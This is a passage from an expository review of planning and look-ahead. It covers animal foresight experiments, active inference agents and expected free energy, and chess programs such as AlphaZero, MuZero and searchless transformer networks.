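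Lind says his model does not yet cover birds that store food. In 2007, Caroline Raby and colleagues reported an experiment in which western scrub-jays learned that they got breakfast in one room but not in another. When the birds unexpectedly got the chance to store nuts in the evening, they stored more in the room without breakfast. They had not been rewarded for storing food there before, so their behaviour is harder to explain by the past value of the action, although an inborn tendency to store food in places linked with hunger might produce the same result.

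Santino, a chimpanzee at Furuvik Zoo in Sweden, collected stones and threw them at visitors. Osvath and Karvonen (2012), in *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee*, report that visitors backed away whenever he made an aggressive display. He then began approaching calmly, and the next day he fetched a heap of hay, placed it near the visitors' area and hid projectiles under it. They argue that he was producing a new event rather than repeating an old one, and that he might have recombined memories to imagine it. Their observations are detailed but cover only one animal, whose earlier experiences nobody could control.

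### Expecting one future or several

An animal that imagines the future might imagine only one possible future. In the five-room building, suppose the door between B and D is locked on 45% of days, and two machines that look ahead can't tell whether it's locked until they reach B. The first considers only the most likely outcome, an open door, so it gives B its usual score of 0.9 and goes there. The second considers both outcomes and gives B 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.66, or about 0.79. It goes through C instead, because that route is worth 0.81.

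Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf devised a simple test of this ability in 2016. An experimenter drops a treat into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, and the participant tries to catch it. The treat can come out of either exit, so the only sure way to catch it is to put a hand under each. Leahy, Huemer and colleagues (2022) report in *Minimal representations of possibility at age 3* that children aged two and a half almost always cover one exit and miss the treat about half the time. Children don't spontaneously and consistently cover both exits until they are four.

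Redshaw, Suddendorf and their colleagues tested 14 apes and monkeys across several studies. *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?* (Redshaw and Suddendorf, 2024) reports that three chimpanzees, one orangutan and one capuchin monkey covered both exits at some point without training. All five then went back to covering one. So they could make the movement, but apparently didn't realise it guaranteed success. The elephants in *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* did about as well as two-year-old children.

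To explain this, Brian Leahy and Susan Carey suggested in 2020 that a young child simulates one outcome, such as the treat coming out on the left, and treats it as a fact. They call this a *minimal* representation of possibility, as opposed to a *modal* one, which marks each outcome as merely possible. A child with a minimal representation anticipates something absent but has no reason to cover the other exit.

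Later experiments by Leahy and colleagues support this. In one, a coin goes into a single chest and another coin goes into one of a pair, but the child can't see which. The child must then choose a chest to throw away. One child explained that there was a coin in the single chest and another in a particular chest of the pair, so he could throw away the third. He could not have known which chest of the pair held the coin, but he had apparently imagined one possible location and taken it for the real one.

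Failing the tube test could have other causes. *Young children's capacity to imagine and prepare for certain and uncertain future outcomes* raises the possibility that small children have trouble preparing for any two events, even when both are certain. Megan Lambert and Osvath tested something similar in chimpanzees in 2018. When two treats fell through two separate tubes, the chimpanzees covered both exits in 24.4% of trials. When one treat fell unpredictably through one of the tubes, they did so in 3.4%. Chimpanzees evidently find it hard to cover two exits, and harder when the outcome is uncertain. A child might also pass the test without thinking about where the treat could go, simply by matching one hand to each exit.

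In 2023, Jan Engelmann and colleagues reported a more encouraging result. They presented sixteen chimpanzees with two platforms holding food. A falling stone would tip a platform and the food would be lost unless the chimpanzee held that platform steady. The chimpanzees held both platforms in 72% of trials when the stone fell through a forked tube that could send it to either one, and in 49% when it fell through a single tube above one platform.

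Redshaw and Suddendorf are unconvinced, partly because the chimpanzees so often held both platforms even when only one was in danger. On the first trial, the difference was just eight chimpanzees against seven. Redshaw and Suddendorf also suggest that the forked tube may have drawn attention to both pieces of food, so that the chimpanzees were thinking "I want this *and* that" rather than "the stone may fall here *or* there". This is plausible, and one could test it by adding a second tube that obviously can't deliver the stone. The difference of 23 percentage points shows that the chimpanzees responded to the forked tube, but not that they understood that only one of the two outcomes could happen.

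They allow that an animal might represent each possibility without representing that only one of them can happen, and they cite recordings by Kenneth Kay and colleagues (2020) in support. As rats approached a fork in a maze, groups of hippocampal cells for the left and right paths fired alternately, switching about eight times a second. The rat's brain represented both futures within a fraction of a second, although in this case the rat itself would choose between them.

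## Active inference agents that evaluate possible futures

The place cells that Kay's group recorded switched between representing the left and right paths, but this doesn't explain how a brain might weigh one path against the other. *Active inference*, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues began to develop in the 2000s, is one possible explanation. Programmers have also used it to build artificial agents, which choose by looking ahead and place a value on gaining information. Some supporters apply the same mathematics to single cells, engine governors and anything else that keeps its form, which raises the question of whether these systems really contain the models used in the mathematics.

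### Scoring present beliefs

An active inference agent must infer the state of the world from *observations*, such as a light or a smell, using a *generative model*. The model consists of the transition function and the probability $P(o \mid s)$ of each observation $o$ in each state $s$. A "belief" is a probability distribution over states, and it doesn't have to be conscious.

Suppose food is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a light points to the correct side 95% of the time. The light points left. By Bayes's rule, the agent should now be 95% sure that the food is on the left. With many states, the exact calculation becomes impractical, so the agent adjusts an approximate belief $Q(s)$ to make its *free energy* as small as possible:

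$$F = \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ln Q(s) - \ln P(o,s)] = D_{KL}[Q(s) \,\|\, P(s \mid o)] - \ln P(o)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_Q$ is an average weighted by $Q$. The term $D_{KL}$ measures how far the approximate belief is from the exact one, and is zero only when they match. The last term, *surprise*, is large when the observation is improbable under the model. Bellingrath (2024) explains in *The emergence of subjective temporality* that free energy is never less than surprise, and equals it when the belief is exact.

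In the example, an agent that ignores the light and stays at 50% has a free energy of 1.52. Moving to 95% reduces it to 0.69, which is the surprise of seeing the light point left. An agent that becomes completely certain overshoots and has a free energy of 0.74.

### Scoring a course of action

Free energy can't score an action the agent hasn't taken, because there is no observation yet. The agent instead averages over the observations its model predicts. The result is the *expected free energy* of a course of action $\pi$:

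$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s \mid \pi)}[\ln Q(s \mid \pi) - \ln Q(s \mid o,\pi) - \ln P(o \mid C)]$$

$Q(s \mid \pi)$ is what the agent expects to happen if it follows $\pi$, and $Q(s \mid o,\pi)$ is what it would believe after also observing $o$. The last term contains the agent's preferences $C$, expressed as probabilities. If food has a log-preference of 2 and an empty room has 0, food is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as an empty room under the preference distribution. The agent then acts to make outcomes match this distribution.

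The formula has two standard decompositions. The first separates what the agent would learn from what it would get:

$$G(\pi) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid \pi)}\, D_{KL}[Q(s \mid o,\pi) \,\|\, Q(s \mid \pi)]}_{\text{information gain}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid \pi)}[\ln P(o \mid C)]}_{\text{expected preference}}$$

Lower is better, so the agent favours actions that would change its beliefs a lot or lead to observations it prefers. The other decomposition gives the same number as a sum of two costs:

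$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{KL}[Q(o \mid \pi) \,\|\, P(o \mid C)]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid \pi)}\, H[P(o \mid s)]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Risk is the mismatch between predicted and preferred observations. Ambiguity is high when an observation would be hard to predict even if the state were known. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates ambiguity with a person who loses their keys at night and looks under the streetlight first, because they will see clearly there.

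### A rat, a cue and two arms

A simulated rat starts in the centre of a T-shaped maze. Food is in the left or right arm with equal chance, and the other arm gives an electric shock. A cue in the bottom arm always shows correctly where the food is. The rat has two moves, and once it enters the left or right arm it can't leave. Food has a log-preference of 2, the shock −2 and every other outcome 0.

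| Plan | Information gain | Expected preference | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go to the cue, then to the arm it shows | 0.69 | 2 | 2.69 |
| Guess an arm and stay there | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Stay in the centre | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The totals are expected free energy with the sign reversed, leaving out a constant that is the same for every plan. Learning which of two equally likely arms has the food is worth $\ln 2$, or 0.69. A guess yields the same information, because getting food or a shock shows the rat which arm has the food, but by then the rat can't use that information.

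The rat's score for the cue depends on how much information its model predicts the cue would provide. If the rat learns that the cue is right only 75% of the time, the first plan's score drops to 1.69. If it learns that the cue is broken, the score drops to 0.69, no better than guessing. The rat could make either change to its model without another trip through the maze, just as the look-ahead machine in the five-room building could delete a door from its list.

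The first plan would beat a guess by 2 to 0 on preference alone, so it would be best even without the information term. It does better because the rat's second move depends on what it sees at the cue. Active inference agents don't always take this dependence into account.

### Beliefs about later beliefs

Early active inference agents scored fixed sequences of actions. For the T-maze, these sequences include "cue, then left" and "cue, then right", but not "cue, then whichever arm it shows". Each sequence ends in the wrong arm half the time, so its expected preference is 0. If the agent counts the information only once, both sequences that start with the cue score 0.69, the same as guessing.

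Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, fixed this by having the agent work out what it would believe after each possible observation, and what it would then do. They call this kind of inference "sophisticated" because the agent has beliefs about its own later beliefs, as well as about the results of its actions. The score of an action becomes recursive:

$$G(a_t) = G_{\text{next}}(a_t) + \mathbb{E}_{Q(o_{t+1} \mid a_t)}\,\mathbb{E}_{Q(a_{t+1} \mid o_{t+1})}[\,G(a_{t+1} \mid o_{t+1})\,]$$

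The first term, $G_{\text{next}}$, is the expected free energy of the next move alone. The second term averages the scores of later moves over the observations the agent might get and the actions it would probably choose in response. The calculation is so a tree search in which each branch is a possible belief. To keep the tree manageable, the agent abandons a branch when its probability falls below 1/16. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) extends the tree to two agents by alternating between one agent's actions and the other's.

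In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that knows the transition function and cares overwhelmingly about reward. They proved that scoring fixed sequences of actions guarantees the reward-maximising choice only if the agent plans a single step ahead. The recursive version guarantees it for any finite number of steps, because for such an agent it coincides with *backward induction*, which works back from the last decision to the first.

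Friston and colleagues ran 32 trials in a maze like the one above, with a 95% reliable cue. After the first couple of trials, the food was always on the left. A rat that looked two moves ahead visited the cue until it was confident of this, and from trial 16 it went straight to the food. A rat that looked one move ahead valued the cue only for its information. It was less sure of its choices and gave up the cue sooner, at trial 10, which happened to be an advantage here. A third rat looked one move ahead and ignored information. It found the cue no more attractive than the centre, so it sometimes stayed where it was and learned nothing.

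They then made the cue mildly unpleasant, with a cost of 1. In the simplified example, the plan that starts with the cue would still be worth 1.69 to a rat that looks two moves ahead. A one-step rat would score the cue at 0.69 − 1 = −0.31, which is worse than staying in the centre. In the simulation, the two-step rat kept visiting the cue at first, while the one-step rat never left the centre. (On the simplified scores, the one-step rat would have gambled on an arm, so the simulated one must have rated the arms lower.)

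How far an agent looks ahead also matters when nothing is uncertain. In an 8×8 grid with known shock locations, rats that looked one or three moves ahead got stuck behind a barrier near the centre, where they preferred to be. Leaving would have meant moving away from the target for a while, and they didn't look far enough ahead to find the benefit. A rat that looked four moves ahead took the shortest route, eight moves long.

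### Reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour

Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, use differences like these to define three kinds of behaviour:

- *Reactive* behaviour responds to stimuli without anticipating what an action will lead to. They include thermostats here, and also agents that look up cached values.
- *Sentient* behaviour depends on beliefs about the observations that would follow from each possible action. In their phrase, the model has "counterfactual depth".
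- *Intentional* behaviour aims at a particular end state, which may be many steps away.

"Sentient" is a confusing label, since it usually means able to feel, and they leave open whether their account has any bearing on feelings. They took the word from a 2022 experiment in which neurons in a dish learned to hit the ball in the video game Pong. Critics had objected to that use of the word.

On the definitions used for the five rooms, planning begins with the second kind, because a sentient agent already compares actions by their predicted results. The third adds a destination and an efficient way to reach it, which Friston and colleagues call *inductive planning*. In the five-room building, with the machine in A and the food in D, it works like this:

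1. List the rooms from which one move reaches D. These are B and E.
2. List the rooms from which one move reaches B or E. These include A, where the machine is, so the food is two moves away.
3. The next move must therefore end in B or E. Give every other option a large cost, which rules out C.
4. Choose among the remaining options by expected free energy. Only B is left.

If someone shuts the door between B and D, the first list contains only E, the second adds C, and the third adds A. The machine goes to C at once. The method needs only a list of possible moves, not their probabilities, so it is fast even for distant goals. But the agent must know exactly what its goal is and which moves are possible. Friston and colleagues conclude that a baby can't act intentionally in their sense, because it lacks a precise enough model.

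They tested the method on a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, with four balls on three towers and 360 possible arrangements. Two agents tried the same 100 problems. Both calculated expected free energy only one move ahead, and one also used inductive planning. The agent without inductive planning could move towards arrangements that looked similar to the target, which was enough for problems of up to four moves, but it failed whenever five or more were necessary. The agent with inductive planning solved every problem.

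This large difference mostly shows the value of searching backward from a goal. If every move counts as one step, the first two stages of inductive planning are Dijkstra's algorithm starting at the destination. A route planner with a list of the 360 arrangements would do just as well.

The Pong simulations bear more directly on living things. The simulated agent received no reward. When it missed the ball, it got random input, as the neurons in the dish had. It learned that missing led to observations it couldn't predict, and it moved the paddle to avoid these highly ambiguous states. After about a minute of simulated time, it sustained rallies of up to seven hits. On a wider, shorter court, its rallies were no longer than four hits until the researchers specified hitting the ball as an intended state and added inductive planning. It then played fluently within about three minutes.

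The real neuron cultures also produced short rallies but never played fluently, and Friston and colleagues suggest that their behaviour was sentient but not intentional. The cultures' resemblance to a simulation that plans one step ahead is weak evidence for this, because a reactive rule that loosely links the ball's position to the paddle's movement might also produce short rallies. To distinguish planning from reacting, researchers would need to change the task, for example by reversing the paddle's controls, and check whether the neurons could use what they had already learned about the ball. Friston and colleagues also suggest that insects might be sentient and mammals intentional, but their simulations did not test either claim.

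### Learning from errors in place of planning

Some active inference agents don't plan. *On Predictive Planning and Counterfactual Learning in Active Inference* (Paul, Isomura and Razi, 2024) compares a planner with an agent that stores how strongly to favour each action in each state. After acting, this agent multiplies its adjustment by $1 - 2\Gamma$, where $\Gamma$ is a measure of risk. When things go badly, $\Gamma$ jumps to 0.9, the multiplier becomes −0.8, and the agent weakens the actions it has just taken. When $\Gamma$ has fallen to 0.2, the multiplier is 0.6 and the agent strengthens them. Although the method is called "counterfactual learning", the agent only looks up what it has stored when it acts.

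The two agents did well at different tasks. One task was balancing a pole on a moving cart, which calls for quick reactions. The learner did this better than the planners, even after the researchers halved the allowed range of movement after 100 attempts. The other was a maze with 900 locations, where the best route takes 47 steps and random wandering takes about 9,000. The planner learned to get through it within ten attempts. The learner needed far more practice but used no computation for planning.

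The rules for both agents can be derived from the same principle of minimising free energy. So a system doesn't necessarily plan just because it minimises free energy, even if its programmers designed it to do so.

### Planning in a learned model

In most of these simulations, the programmers supplied the model or at least its structure. In *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) built an agent that has to learn both how to represent the state and how its actions change that state. It learns these with neural networks and tracks its uncertainty about their last layer. At every step, it simulates possible trajectories, adjusts its planned actions to lower their expected free energy, and takes only the first action. It has no cached values or learned policy.

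They tested it on four standard control problems:

- a pendulum that has to swing upright
- a weak car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill
- the acrobot, a two-part arm that has to lift its tip above a line
- a cart that has to swing a hanging pole upright

The reward is the same everywhere except near the goal, so until the agent has reached the goal once, it can't tell from the reward where to go. The table shows what share of its tenth attempt each agent spent at the goal, averaged over ten runs.

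| Problem | Expected free energy | Same agent without information gain | Best other method | Random actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 75% | 0% | 27% | 3% |
| Car on a hill | 38% | 0% | 33% | 32% |
| Acrobot | 21% | 0% | 13% | 3% |
| Cart and pole | 89% | 89% | 42% | 5% |

The best of the other methods was always a version of PETS, which also plans with learned neural networks. PETS can include a bonus for exploring, and Nuijten and de Vries chose the best bonus for each problem, while their own agent used the same settings throughout. The result for the car is weak evidence because the car gets stuck at a place inside the goal region, so even random actions keep it in that region for a third of the time.

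Without the information term (third column), the agent had the same kind of model and the same planner, but it did worse than random actions on three of the problems. The goal was too far away for its simulated trajectories to reach, so every plan had the same score and the agent stayed near the start. On the acrobot, it visited 0.2% of the possible states, compared with 17% for the full agent. The cart and pole was an exception because random movements often swing the pole upright, so the agent discovered the goal by accident.

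Look-ahead can therefore fail even when a system uses a world model to compare options. If the good outcomes are beyond its horizon, the comparison gives it no reason to act. The information term gives the agent a reason to go to places it has never been, because it can predict that its model will be unreliable there. As the agent's model improved, the information gain fell and its preferences came to determine its choices.

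The agent's designers still supply its reward function and control how much it explores, though they do this through the scale of its preferences instead of the bonus used in PETS. The agent updates its model only every 100 steps, so if the world changes, it can go on planning with the old model until the next update. When the researchers put walls near the cart, the agent failed in all six runs because its smooth model couldn't represent a collision.

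### Whose model is it?

Anyone can find the generative model in all these programs by reading the code. Finding one in an organism is harder, especially because active inference belongs to a broader theory, the *free energy principle*. According to this principle, anything that keeps a boundary between itself and its surroundings will look as if it minimises free energy. The boundary is a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that separates the inside from the outside. Once we know the state of the blanket, learning about the inside tells us nothing more about the outside.

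In 2020, Manuel Baltieri, Christopher Buckley and Jelle Bruineberg gave an active inference account of Watt's governor, deriving its behaviour from a generative model of a steam engine. In their equations, the arms "perceive" the engine's speed and the valve "acts" to reduce the difference between the actual and predicted speed. Taking the governor apart would not reveal this model, and they concluded that an observer supplies it. They also concluded that a theory able to describe almost any system as minimising prediction errors may explain little about minds. Virgo and colleagues reached a similar point with their doorstop. The governor account uses free energy only for present beliefs. It includes no expected free energy, because the governor has no alternative courses of action to score.

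Expected free energy can also merely describe an agent's behavior. Da Costa and colleagues argue in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* that any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some implicit model of predictions and preferences. They explicitly set aside what the agent represents. Their result can't distinguish an agent that looks ahead from one that follows stored values, because it gives both an as-if model.

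Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) made a broader criticism in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. They separate two projects that they think the literature confuses. In "inference with a model", researchers treat an organism as using a model of its surroundings and try to work out what that model contains. In "inference within a model", researchers model both the organism and its surroundings, then infer the organism's real boundary from their own model. They consider the first a legitimate research programme but argue that the second needs further philosophical premises, because success with the mathematics doesn't show that features of the scientist's model exist in the world.

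Their example is the knee-jerk reflex. Either a command from the patient's brain or a tap from a doctor's hammer can trigger the spinal neurons that make the leg kick. In a network of causes, a variable's Markov blanket includes its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The blanket around the brain's command therefore includes the hammer, which hardly anyone would count as part of the patient's boundary. If a scientist adds the tendon to the network, between the hammer and the neurons, the tendon replaces the hammer in the blanket, even though nothing about the patient has changed.

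This is a strong argument against finding boundaries by mathematics alone. It doesn't show that organisms lack internal models, and Bruineberg and colleagues don't claim that it does. They note that many supporters of the free energy principle say an agent *is* a model of its environment rather than has one.

The journal published their paper with many replies. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) urges them to go further, arguing that even if one accepts these blankets, they don't achieve what their supporters expect. Kiefer and Hohwy, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, instead defend a realist view of blankets. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) argues that to foresee the results of its own actions, a system needs to represent the boundary between itself and the world, so that it can distinguish what it causes from what merely happens. On this view, the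 boundary that matters for planning is part of the organism's own model.

In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) agree that Watt's governor is a model only from an observer's point of view, but think that brains may *have* models and use them. They suggest that having a model could allow a system to imagine things and to consider what would happen if things were different. They treat the difference between being a model and having one as a matter of degree, and propose that researchers are justified in saying that a system has a model when doing so leads to new, testable predictions.

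This standard is sensible, and the T-maze shows what meeting it would require. A real rat that visits the cue before choosing an arm behaves as active inference predicts. But it could also learn to do this from cached values, as Lind's simulated ravens learned to take a stone, if it stored separate values for what to do after each cue. The two explanations predict different behavior if the rat learns, away from the maze, that the cue has become unreliable. A rat that scores plans by what it expects to find out should stop making the detour on its next trip, while one that relies on cached values will keep visiting the cue until it learns from further trips that the visits no longer help it find the reward.

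## Chess programs with and without search

Researchers have to infer from a rat's behaviour whether it uses a model, but with a chess program they can also switch off the search, replace a learned model with the real rules, or change a few numbers inside a network and see whether it still finds the right move. Some of these experiments suggest that a network can look ahead even without a built-in search procedure.

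### Searching with the rules

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. One part is a simulator that contains the rules, takes any position and move, and returns the next position. This is an explicit model, like the list of doors in the five-room building. The other part is a neural network that takes a position and returns a probability for each move and a value $v$ that estimates the result of the game.

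A chess position typically has about 30 legal moves, so no program can follow every line of play to the end. AlphaZero uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which spends most of its time on promising lines:

1. Start from the current position and follow moves through the tree of positions examined so far, until the simulator produces one that isn't in the tree.
2. Add that position to the tree and run the network on it.
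3. Use the resulting value to update the average value of every move on the way there.
4. Repeat this hundreds of times, then play the move that the search tried most often.

In the first step, the program picks the move with the highest score

$$Q + 1.25\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{all}}}}{1+N}$$

where $Q$ is the move's average value so far, $P$ is the network's probability for it, $N$ is how often the search has tried it, and $N_{\text{all}}$ is the total for all moves from that position. (The constant comes from AlphaZero's successor, MuZero.)

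Suppose a player can capture a pawn or sacrifice a knight, and values run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. The network gives the capture a probability of 0.8 and the sacrifice 0.2. After four simulations, the capture has averaged 0.4 over three tries, and the sacrifice has a value of 0.5 from its only try. The formula gives the capture a score of 0.9 and the sacrifice 0.75, so the search tries the capture again. This time it finds a strong reply, and the new position is worth 0 to the player. The capture's average drops to 0.3 and its score to 0.75, while the sacrifice's score rises to 0.78. The next simulation therefore tries the sacrifice.

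After each game against itself, AlphaZero adjusts its network to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here $z$ is the result of the game, $\pi_a$ is the share of simulations that the search spent on move $a$, and $p_a$ is the probability that the network gave it. The first term trains the network to predict results, and the second trains it to propose the moves that the search favoured. The network thus stores some of the results of past searches, and later searches start from better guesses.

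In a 100-game match against Stockfish, a champion chess program, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest. It examined 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. Both programs meet the standards for planning used for the five rooms, because the positions in their search trees represent absent states and they choose moves by comparing what follows from each. If a tournament banned castling, someone could delete it from AlphaZero's simulator. The search would immediately stop considering it, but the network's values would still reflect games with castling.

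### MuZero's learned model

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator with a learned one. Their program, MuZero, has three learned functions:

- The *representation function* turns the observations so far into an internal state: $s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t)$.
- The *dynamics function* takes an internal state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next internal state: $r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$.
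- The *prediction function* takes an internal state and returns move probabilities and a value: $p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$.

MuZero searches much as AlphaZero does, except that $g$ produces each new position in the tree. It still receives a list of legal moves for the current position, but not for the positions it reaches while searching. The search can continue past checkmate, where MuZero is trained to keep predicting the same result.

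To train the functions, MuZero takes a stretch of a recorded game, encodes the first position with $h$, and feeds the next five moves into $g$ one at a time. At each step it compares its predictions with three targets: the reward $u$ that actually followed, the eventual outcome $z$, and the shares $\pi$ that its search gave to each move at that point in the game. The total error is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\left[\ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\right]$$

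again with a penalty on large weights. In board games, $z$ is the final result. In video games, it is the reward over the next few steps plus the search's estimate of what comes later.

This formula does not compare the internal state with a board. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the transition function has no training target of its own. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the internal state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". The state could leave out a trapped pawn that will never affect the game, or store the position in a form no person would recognise as chess. MuZero nevertheless matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a record on a collection of 57 Atari video games.

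### Right values from wrong states

The idea behind this kind of training is *value equivalence*, the principle that a model only has to be right about what affects the value of actions. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, give a precise version. Let $v_\pi(s)$ be the total reward, discounted for delay, that an agent can expect if it starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$, and let $\tilde v_\pi(s)$ be the total that the model predicts. The model is *proper value equivalent* for a set of policies $\Pi$ if

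$$\tilde v_\pi(s) = v_\pi(s) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every } \pi \text{ in } \Pi$$

Suppose a machine can pull a lever, which takes it to a room with a prize of 0.5, or go through a door to a room with a prize of 0.7. It can never reach two other rooms, one with a prize of 1 and one with nothing. No room has an exit. A model might predict that the lever leads to one of the two unreachable rooms, with equal chances. It would always predict the wrong room for the lever, but it would give the lever the correct value of 0.5, so a planner using it would rightly choose the door.

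Grimm and colleagues proved that if a model is proper value equivalent for all deterministic policies, any policy optimal in the model is also optimal in the real environment. Many models can meet this condition, including models that get irrelevant details completely wrong. They also showed that, under mild assumptions, reducing MuZero's training error pushes its model towards proper value equivalence.

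The guarantee holds only while the rewards stay the same. If someone puts a prize of 1 in the empty room, the faulty model values the lever at 1 and the planner pulls it, although the lever still leads to 0.5. The look-ahead machine in the five rooms could adapt to a new goal after a change to one entry. MuZero needs more training, because its dynamics function produces the rewards along with the next states.

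Internal states can contain enough information to reconstruct a board, even though they don't have to depict one. For *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained versions of MuZero with an extra network that turned internal states back into boards or screens. In Go on a 9×9 board, the reconstructions were accurate a few moves ahead and blurry after 20. In the video game Breakout, the ball was missing even from reconstructions of the current screen. Because the training rewarded accurate reconstructions, the internal states may have included details that ordinary MuZero would leave out.

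### Policies unlike MuZero's own

MuZero learns from games it has played, so its model may be unreliable for actions it rarely takes. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested this on balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout. The researchers trained 30 agents on each of the first two tasks and 20 on Breakout, then compared the rewards the models predicted with the actual rewards.

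The errors for MuZero's own policy were close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily up to the limits of the test, 10 steps for the first two tasks and 5 for Breakout. He and colleagues then tried every sequence of eight actions in the pole task and every sequence of four in the other tasks. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the worse its model predicted the rewards. In the first two tasks, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits what planning can achieve, because a search can't pick out a better policy if the model doesn't show that it is better.

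They also ran the search without the learned move probabilities, so that it explored all actions equally, and replaced the learned values with random play inside the model. This search worked to some extent on the pole task but failed completely on the other two. The same search with a perfect model did much better. They concluded that the move probabilities both save time and keep the search near actions for which the model is accurate.

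They did not test board games, where the learned model may be better. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave a trained MuZero up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training, and it played as well as AlphaZero with the real rules. On Atari games, more search helped only slightly. MuZero played them well even when it took the action its network rated highest without searching, which suggests that the network had learned much of what earlier searches found.

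### Chess in a single pass

If a network can store the results of search, it might play well without searching. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took ten million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, with 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take one processor about 24 years to compute. They then trained a network with 270 million adjustable numbers to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move.

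To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest score, without ever examining a later position. Its blitz rating on Lichess was 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but 2299 against other programs. This may be because programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely and don't resign lost positions.

Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament between programs. AlphaZero and its open-source successor, Leela Chess Zero, each played in two versions, one with search and one using only the part of the network that proposes moves.

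| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2299 | not tested |
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | not tested | 2711 |

On this scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about three quarters of the available game points. Search raised the ratings of both AlphaZero and Leela by far more than 200 points, and the imitator was still rated about 400 points below the program it imitated.

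Is imitating a planner's output planning? Stockfish did the original look-ahead, as Schoppers's planner did for his robots. But this network isn't a table of stored answers, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in its training data. Ruoss and colleagues describe it as an approximation of Stockfish's algorithm, though they say it "cannot explicitly plan ahead". Like a cached value, the network's score for a move doesn't include what the move leads to. This matters in winning positions, because every forced checkmate counts as a 100% chance of winning. The network may start one mating sequence, switch to another on the next move, and eventually fail to win. The researchers therefore had to let Stockfish choose whenever the top five moves all scored above 99%.

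Strong play alone doesn't show whether the network looks ahead internally. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), which describes networks built by the Leela team, gives an example of "long-term planning" in which a network without search finds a famous king march by the grandmaster Nigel Short. The network could have looked ahead, or it could have recognised a type of position in which the king should advance. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, reviewed 84 groups of chess studies and did not count good moves alone as evidence of look-ahead or planning.

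Changing the game gives a better test. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network of the same size to copy Stockfish's best move. They removed unusual positions, such as those with three white queens, from the training data, then tested the network on positions unlike any in that data.

| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
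| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary games | 100% | 56% |
| More pieces of one type than a game starts with | 97% | 30% |
| Starting positions with a shuffled back row (Chess960) | 96% | 23% |
| Artificial boards with 3 to 15 white knights | 90% | 2% |

The network's knowledge of how pieces move carried over to unfamiliar boards, so the network seems to contain a usable part of the transition function. Its choice of moves carried over less well, though the 23% figure understates its performance, because a starting position offers many good moves and 89% of the network's choices were among Stockfish's top ten. In full games of Chess960, the network was weaker than programs that search.

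Mészáros and colleagues also used Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and Black wins by capturing everything. The network's only input is the position, so users can't specify this new goal. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde as Black either, because it searches for checkmate, but programmers have made a version with the new rules and goal.

### The square of the third move

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether Leela's network looks ahead internally when the external search is switched off. The network had learned to imitate the search results of an earlier Leela model. Each of its 15 layers has a separate list of numbers, called *activations*, for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test which squares matter to a decision.

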